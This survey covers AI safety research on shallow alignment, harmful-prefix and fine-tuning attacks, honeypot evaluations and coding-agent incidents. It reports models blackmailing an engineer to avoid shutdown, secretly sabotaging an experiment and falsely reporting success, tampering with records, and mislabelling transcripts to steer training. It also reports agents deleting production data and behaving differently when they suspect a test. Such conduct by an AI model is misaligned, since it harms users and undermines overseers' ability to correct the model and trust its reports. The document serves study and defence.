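If models never see a harmful answer that turns into a refusal, developers can write some. Qi and colleagues call these safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$, with the loss

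$$-\ln \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

As with reset tokens, the model reads the harmful text but does not learn to write it, although here the harmful text stays in the answer. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2's chat version on 256 such examples, along with ordinary requests that it had to keep answering as before.

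| Imposed harmful tokens | Harmful completions before | Harmful completions after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Its rate of harmful answers under varied sampling settings fell from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent.

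Lyu and colleagues show that the gain comes from training the model to turn back from a harmful answer, not from extra safety data. They fine-tuned Llama-2 in two ways on the same requests and refusals, then supplied the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The model completed 80.4 per cent of answers harmfully after ordinary refusal training, and 9.0 per cent after training in which harmful openings preceded the refusals.

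What the model learns this way still depends partly on where the harmful text appears. Lyu and colleagues also placed 50 harmful tokens at a random point inside a refusal. The model trained on harmful openings then continued harmfully 22.3 per cent of the time. They reduced this to 3.4 per cent by trying 32 insertion points for each training example and training on the one from which the model was most likely to continue harmfully. Neither method worked well against longer openings. After 100 imposed tokens at the start, both models completed about 21 per cent of answers harmfully.

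The protection weakens further at greater depths. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Gemma-2 trained with recovery examples the first 500 tokens of long harmful answers as the start of its own answers. It refused in 47 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary chat version refused in at most 1.3 per cent.

Young's analysis suggests one reason why safety training may not reach far into an answer. Young proposes a training objective that penalises a model, at every position after a harmful opening, for giving a low probability to words that begin a refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, a model that responds optimally to this penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of starting to refuse. Adding 5 would raise a 1 per cent chance to 60 per cent, but a 0.01 per cent chance to only 1.5 per cent. If a base model almost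 never starts to refuse after several pages of harmful text, a penalty strong enough to change this might also damage its ordinary writing.

Young also objects that stopping halfway through an answer to refuse may sometimes be worse than finishing it and adding context. For example, a user who has half the instructions for shutting down a dangerous machine may be safer if the model gives the rest.

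### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later models still have this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a 25-token opening cut refusals from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent in several models, including gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Refusals fell more slowly in Claude Sonnet 4, which they regard as an example of deep alignment, but were below 25 per cent after 100 tokens. They looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed cases where a model changed course without using one.

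Bach and colleagues compared four chat models before and after a training method based on their penalty. All began with an imposed harmful opening.

| Model | Harmful completions before | Harmful completions after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The newer models were far more likely than Llama-2 to complete a harmful answer, and the remedy worked less well on them. Results from Llama-2 alone may therefore make the problem look smaller and the remedy look more effective than they are.

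There is less public evidence about the leading closed models of 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to imposed openings. A model can evidently do better on ordinary safety tests without becoming more resistant to imposed openings.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models still had much of the ability that seemed to be missing. Safety training always places refusals directly after the marker that starts the model's turn. When the researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, models often refused. Claude Sonnet 4 did so over 95 per cent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The models seem to have learned to refuse at the start of a turn, and to have treated the inserted marker as the start of a new one.

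### When the answer begins with reasoning

A reasoning model's first tokens are part of its reasoning, so a refusal phrase no longer comes first, but the decision may be just as early. In the four reasoning models that Ri and colleagues studied, the first word of the reasoning was almost useless for predicting a refusal. A probe given only that word scored a random refused request above a random accepted one just 50 to 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. A probe given the hidden state at the same position did so 90 to 97 per cent of the time. The first word of the text therefore doesn't reveal the early decision in these models, as the opening text did in Llama-2.

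Training can also move the decision to a later position. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request, then a decision, and then its answer. The effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually disappeared afterwards. The model no longer depends on a refusal phrase, but if it makes the wrong decision, its answer may have little more protection than before.

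Models that reason before answering can have another weak point at the end of the reasoning. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), the internal signal for refusal dropped sharply in several partly aligned models at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. These models could apparently remain inclined to refuse throughout their reasoning and lose that inclination just before the answer.

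Bach and colleagues report a more hopeful result for Qwen-3. Out of 384 answers with an imposed opening, their training raised the number of safe answers that contained reasoning about safety from 9 to 196. They take this as a sign that the model had begun to prevent harm by deliberating. But safe answers without such reasoning also rose, from 6 to 125, so deliberation cannot explain all of the improvement. Written reasoning rarely changed the outcome in the experiments of Ri and colleagues, so deliberation may not explain most of the increase in safe answers with reasoning either.

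### How quickly fine-tuning removes it

Shallow alignment is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. When no opening was imposed on its answers, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. Each step used 64 examples, so in six steps the model went through the set fewer than four times.

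The push of $1 - p$ helps explain the speed. A safe model gives the first words of a harmful answer a tiny probability $p$, so training it to imitate them produces a push close to 1. Later words are much more predictable once the answer has begun, so the push on them is smaller. Fine-tuning therefore acts most strongly on the few tokens where safety training has most of its effect, and the measured updates were largest there.

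Harmless data can have a similar but milder effect. Training Llama-2 to summarise chat conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent, but barely changed Gemma's rate.

To test whether the first tokens were responsible, Qi and colleagues changed the loss so that each token has less influence on training as its probability rises above the original model's. They made this limit strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as in the original model, its influence falls to about 2 per cent of normal at positions two to five, but only to 89 per cent at later positions. After training on the harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent under the standard loss. After training on summaries, the rate was 3.2 per cent, and the model's summaries were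 almost as good as with the standard loss. On school mathematics, however, the model scored 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this loss. It offers no protection once someone has a copy of the weights, because they can then fine-tune the model with a different loss. It also preserves shallow alignment without making it deeper.

Training on recovery examples gives some protection against later fine-tuning, though the results depend on the test. Bach and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered 21.4 per cent of direct harmful requests, compared with 4.4 per cent if it had first been trained on recovery examples. But when Zhang and colleagues started a recovery-trained Gemma-2's answers with 100 harmful tokens, they found that 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut its refusals from 90 to 10 per cent. Harmless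 fine-tuning may therefore remove a model's ability to stop partway through a harmful answer while leaving its ability to refuse at the start. Harmful fine-tuning can still remove both abilities.

The model's recognition of harm lasts longer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the reinserted marker. In Gemma-2, it still detected over 99 per cent of harmful answers after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, and about 90 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful data.

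## Does learned prevention hold in new situations?

In 2025 Anthropic found a case where its safety training had not carried over to a new situation. It gave models from several companies fictional jobs as agents, and some, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had used ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools.

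Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) looked for the cause and compared remedies. They mostly retrained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained these models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it.

The three main tests were honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns that the man who is about to wipe it is having an affair. The second test gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the third gives it a chance to frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time.

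Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that it arose mainly because safety training had not covered these situations, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been partly tied to the character of Claude, and to have had less influence when the model played someone else.

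### Good conduct without reasons

To reduce misconduct, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios closely resembling the tests. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave in such scenarios, but its misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

The researchers then changed how they produced the examples by having Claude write its answers with an added instruction to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. In the new answers, the assistant behaved the same way but discussed the ethics of its choice more fully. In one, it explained that changing performance data would falsify records, and decided to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of such answers cut misconduct to about 3 per cent, and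 increasing the set from about 30 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 per cent.

The number of examples does not explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers limited each set to 8,000 transcripts. The reasons may not fully explain it either, since the instruction could have improved the answers in other ways. The researchers had turned off hidden reasoning, so the reasons appeared in the visible answers, and the result does not show that a model needs to deliberate before it acts.

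Training a model on near-copies of a test can remove the symptom that the test detects without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of tempting situations of every kind, and its developers test only for blackmail. At first, the test alerts them to a general problem. If they then train on blackmail scenarios until the model stops blackmailing, but it still misbehaves in 18 per cent of other tempting situations, the problem is almost as large as before and the test no longer detects it.

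Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on the near-copies. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the near-copies.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Training on something quite different is a better test of whether a lesson carries over. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which the user, not the model, faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much software should be allowed to do against attacks without human approval. Claude declines to choose a limit, explains why the people who run the grid should decide, and suggests allowing faster responses where the effects are small and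 easy to reverse.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct in the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of them. The model only talked to users in the advice examples, yet it also behaved better as an agent with tools. It did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, which makes it less likely that the training improved its behavior only on the three tests.

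Training on advice about ethical dilemmas achieved very little unless the advice was good. As the last step in writing each example, Claude compared the answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it, much like the revision step in Constitutional AI. The model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time before training, 19 per cent after training on answers without this rewrite, and about 1 per cent after training on the rewritten answers. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

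### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

If a model's expectations of how an AI behaves come from pretraining, developers can try to change them directly. In synthetic document training, the model is trained on AI-written texts that resemble ordinary pretraining material, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, and then receives a small amount of chat training so that it can hold a conversation.

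Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which an AI acts in line with it. None of the stories targeted the honeypots, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, for example how it handled self-criticism or stayed calm. Training on a large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The starting rate was higher than in the earlier experiments because it covered only the blackmail test and came from a model with little other safety training.

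The models learned the constitution's contents better from the documents than from chats with the same information. Adding more documents kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tried. But a blackmail rate of 19 per cent is still very high, and the models did not fully take on the character in the documents. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed.

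To check whether later training would erase the improvement, the researchers gave four versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The benefits of the documents and of good chat examples persisted, and the final models were still better than the one that had started without them. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to harmful chat requests. The tools were of no use for the requests, but the model's behaviour in the honeypots improved faster. Variety in training seems to help even when the added details do not affect the right answer.

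Anthropic has used these methods on every model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original honeypots. This is strong evidence that prevention can extend well beyond the training examples. But the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, and the controlled experiments used only its small and medium-sized models.

### Training on traits instead of harms

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to make open models harmless without showing them any harmful requests. They trained the models to agree with 45 statements like those in personality questionnaires, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 others about traits such as malice and flattery.

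For each statement $x_j$ with correct reply $y_j$, the method looks for the change $\delta$ to the hidden states $f(x_j)$ that most increases the loss, within a size limit. It then trains the model to give the correct reply despite that change:

$$\min_\theta \sum_j \max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_\theta\big(f(x_j)+\delta,\; y_j\big)$$

The aim is to make the traits persist when something pushes the hidden states away from them, as a manipulative prompt might.

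In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the average failure rate on harmful requests from outside the training data fell from 6.9 to 2.6 per cent. The success rate of an automated attack called TAP fell from 26 to 6 per cent. When Le and colleagues reversed the lessons, teaching the model to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones, TAP succeeded 38 per cent of the time. The content of the statements therefore mattered, at least against this attack.

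However, both models in the study had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the statements may have strengthened that training rather than taught harmlessness from scratch. In Llama 2, the same method barely changed TAP's success rate, from 21 to 20 per cent. The trained Llama 3 also refused 97.3 per cent of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, so it was not distinguishing them from harmful ones. Le and colleagues present this rate as an improvement on an older method's 99.6 per cent.

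### New failures in models that passed the old tests

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new situations in which leading models would misbehave. They had an AI auditor simulate workplaces for models from six companies, and described four kinds of failure in these simulations.

In one scenario, an agent works on an experiment that will remove another model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected that the other model will no longer be able to say it withdraws consent, and the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros so that the training would have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered in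 secret, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a perfect score on the original honeypots, interfered in 8 of 20 runs.

In a second scenario, the founder of a failing company wants to hide from investors that he paid himself $35,000. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the founder, sometimes refused, and sometimes used his laptop without permission to warn the investors.

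In the third, Opus 4.5 believes that Anthropic is about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers review its objections and tell it to drop the matter. After the release, it tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. It then gives evidence to a hesitant employee, tells her about the remaining ways to reach outsiders, and helps her write a post that raises the issue. It also tells her several times that she doesn't have to risk her career.

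The fourth failure is the easiest to study because it needs only a single answer. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to support mass surveillance. They asked each model to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the prompt, they warned that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

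Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.8 74.4 per cent. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals like Sonnet's, these rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent. The transcripts had not changed, so the models must have been choosing labels partly for their effect on training. A stricter definition of compliance and an option to give no label each greatly reduced the errors. But with that option and the original definition, Opus 4.8 still gave a wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 26.7 per cent.

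The models gave false labels to protect refusals they recognised as ethical, so these labelling errors don't simply show a failure to learn values. Claude's constitution asks for a narrower response, either objecting openly or declining to continue. A model can therefore apply its values in a new situation without applying the limits on how it may act on them. The study did not test whether teaching models the reasons for good conduct makes this overreach more likely, which developers who rely on such teaching need to know.

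The rates are weak evidence of how common these failures are in everyday use, because Lynch and colleagues set out to find failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. For the labelling task, they also chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower error rates of other companies' models do not show that those models are more reliable. Most of the other rates come from 20 runs per model, and a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent.

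### What a rare behaviour allows an attacker to do

People who want harmful output can look for situations that training missed. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that one manipulative technique worked on an open OpenAI model for one of seven kinds of harm, and a combination of techniques worked for five. They used only 70 prompts.

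Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, that under certain conditions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but does not eliminate it, some prompt can bring it out. This is relevant to reward training with a drift penalty, which never reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

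$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad writer may be tiny. Once the model has read a prompt $s$, the odds that it continues as the bad writer are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each sentence that the bad writer is more likely to produce raises the odds that the text comes from the bad writer. If the bad writer produced the prompt's sentences, the log odds rise by more than some number $\beta$ per sentence on average.

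Every sentence also has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad writer's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$. The theorem states that a prompt can bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

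If $\alpha$ is one in a million, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Making the bad writer a thousand times rarer raises the result only to 4.9, so an attacker who knows what to write needs five sentences instead of four, even though harm to ordinary users falls a thousandfold.

The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof assumes a bad writer that stays bad on average after every prompt. The bad writer must also stay distinguishable from the good one, so that each further sentence provides more evidence. Suppose a model produced a bad sentence at random once in 10,000, whatever came before. No prompt could make its bad behaviour more common. This example is unrealistic because real models respond to context, but it shows that a small remaining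 probability is not enough for the theorem to apply.

Nobody can extract the two writers from a network, so checking whether real models meet the conditions is hard. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2's chat model to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences from this copy. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. However, being disagreeable is a mild fault, and the original might resist prompts for dangerous instructions much better.

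The experiments also suggested that safety training may have a drawback. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model, and a larger $\beta$ shortens the prompt that an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would increase $\beta$.

Defences can force an attacker to use a longer prompt. If the developer begins every conversation with instructions to behave well, the attacker must add text roughly in proportion to their length. The model's own good replies during a conversation also count as evidence for the good writer. The theorem covers only the model, so it does not rule out that a limit on prompt length or a separate filter could protect against the attack.

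### When a model suspects a test

All evidence on how well prevention carries over comes from observing models, mostly in tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes that could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts using the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. Like probes for harm, these may have picked up differences in style, but the hidden states still contain information that the model could use to behave differently in tests.

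Newer models often raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this or changed its behaviour as a result. But if models do behave better when they suspect a test, the results can make prevention look much more effective than it is.

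Let $q$ be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, $r_s$ its rate of misconduct in those cases, and $r_u$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_u$$

Suppose the model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, the developers measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.4 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real cases, it misbehaves in 9.1 per cent of them.

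Some evidence shows that models can behave better when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. Anthropic had trained the model on near-copies of the test, so its original rate of zero may have depended partly on recognising the scenario. Some of the increase may also be a side effect of changing the model's hidden states.

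A simpler experiment changes only the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. This method separates the effect of suspecting a test from the effect of the task itself, but the experiment used one unusual task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

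Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that these published figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

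Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

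Newer models behaved better in the follow-up work. Anthropic and AISI, the two organisations that investigated the incident, disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test would help settle the question, provided the version without them is realistic enough to fool the model.

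## What changes when the output is an action?

A wrong answer usually does harm only when someone relies on it, but a command can do harm as soon as it runs. Agents also work fast enough to finish the damage before anyone has read the first command. In 2026 several people reported that coding agents had destroyed their data. Some of the agents wrote frank apologies afterwards, but the data was recovered only where a copy had survived.

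### Lost data, then an apology

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a first-hand account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and didn't know that it also gave permission to delete volumes. With a single request that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

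When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". It quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them (git tracks versions of code). The deletion was not a git command, so to avoid it the agent would have had to apply the rule's purpose to a different and more dangerous kind of command.

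At first, the most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway later recovered all the data. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the recovery took two days.

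In November, Claude was asked to renumber pages for William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago, and deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his entire current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness," Claude wrote. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox.

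A case from September is less certain because it rests on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports the developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is an average of about 468 files a second, so at that rate someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost nearly 4,700.

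Neither Baude nor PocketOS had asked for anything that a model should refuse. The harm came from a step the agent chose during the work, so checking the original prompt for harm would not have helped. To prevent it, the agent would have had to judge each command, and in the PocketOS case it misjudged what the command would affect.

### Harm that nobody notices for months

Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately, but some harmful actions leave no obvious trace. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed token or fee restrictions on data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on the web-fetching tool.

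Anthropic instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to send a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to recall someone who matched the description, though the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

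The tip did little damage because the site's records listed it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If detectives had spent August following it up, a correction in October could not have given them that time back.

Late detection also delays feedback, and the model may repeat the fault in the meantime. A model that sent one false form a day would have sent 72 before anyone began to fix the fault.

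Developers can search past transcripts for such faults, but they may miss some. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

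### How much repair is worth

A simple formula shows how prevention and repair combine. For each job that an agent does,

$$\text{remaining loss} = p \times L \times (1 - d \times r)$$

where $p$ is the chance of harm, $L$ its size, $d$ the chance that someone notices in time, and $r$ the share of the damage that can then be undone. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs, and a harmful one destroys 100 hours of work.

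| Chance of noticing in time, $d$ | Share that can be undone, $r$ | Hours lost, $p = 0.001$ | Hours lost, $p = 0.0005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 145 | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

Halving $p$ halves the loss in every row. Repair can cut the loss much more, by 85.5 per cent in the middle row, but it does nothing if nobody notices the damage or the damage is permanent. Improving the weaker of $d$ and $r$ helps more. In the middle row with $p = 0.001$, raising $d$ to 0.99 cuts the loss from 145 hours to about 60, while raising $r$ to 0.99 cuts it only to 109.

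The formula leaves out the harm caused by delay. Railway restored all of PocketOS's data, which suggests an $r$ close to 1, but the rental firms had already gone a weekend without it. The share that can be undone also tends to fall with time, as backups expire and other people act on false information.

### Learning about an act that must never happen

Average loss is a poor guide for an act that must not happen even once, such as wiping a hospital's only patient records. If the probability of failure per job is $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 jobs is over 99.99 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a $p$ of about one in a million. Confirming such a low rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million test runs without a failure.

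Reinforcement learning works mainly on acts that the model tries, so on a live system each lesson could cost somebody a database.

An early solution was to let the agent choose its actions but block harmful ones before they took effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person spend four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari games and blocking any catastrophic move. They then trained a second model to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites an earlier lesson.

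Saunders and colleagues calculated that their version would take too much human labour in harder environments. For instance, if one move in 10,000 were dangerous and the blocking model needed 1,000 examples of dangerous ones, people would have to watch 10 million moves. At one move a second, that would take nearly 2,800 hours.

Researchers who train physical robots still face this problem. In most of the methods that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, an operator has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the right action. One method, RLIF, treats a person stepping in as a negative reward, so the robot can learn even if the person's correction is clumsy. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot, and keeps a person as a backup.

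People can also give feedback on behaviour that has not happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that uses a model of the environment to generate imagined behaviour. A person scores this behaviour, and a reward model learns from the scores. In a racing game, the person could give a low score to an imagined drive off the track before any agent has driven a car. In simulated experiments, including one on car racing, the reward models worked well in new environments and required fewer questions than earlier methods. ReQueST also detected reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing what people wanted, before the agent was in use.

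ReQueST assumes that people can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it, which is doubtful when the behaviour is a coding agent's. The request that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A reviewer who saw only that request could not have known that the volume held live data.

### Training in simulated tools

Developers can now let a language model act freely on simulated tools. They might build a fictional company with its own files, database and access tokens. The model's commands change only the fictional database. At the end of each attempt, an automatic check compares the database with what it should contain, and training uses the score in the usual way. The model can repeatedly wipe the database and learn from each failure without harming real customers.

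Simulation also helps with rare harms, because developers can make the dangerous situation common in training. They could leave an access token with more permissions than the task needs in an unrelated file in half of all training tasks, even though real agents might rarely find one.

The scores determine how sure the agent has to be before it acts. Suppose that deleting the right volume earns 1 point, deleting the live database loses $C$ points, and asking the user first earns 0.8. If the agent has picked the right volume with probability $g$, deleting it earns $g - C(1-g)$ on average. With $C = 1$, deleting scores higher than asking on average when $g$ is above 0.9. With $C = 100$, $g$ has to be above 0.998. A small penalty would teach the agent to guess, as the PocketOS agent wrote that it had done, while a large one could produce an agent that asks about every trivial deletion.

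There is some evidence that newer agents are less destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model behaved destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of coding tasks in which testers had supplied the start of its work, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. Because the testers supplied that text, these rates are a poor estimate of everyday behaviour. The comparison also does not show which part of training helped, and practice with tools may not be the only cause, since Kutasov and colleagues improved agents' conduct with written advice about moral dilemmas.

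### Where simulation misleads

A model trained on a simulated tool can learn something false about the real one. If deleting a staging volume never affects live data during training, the model may learn that such deletions are safe. PocketOS lost its database because of that assumption. Developers can include exceptions in the simulation, but only those they think of.

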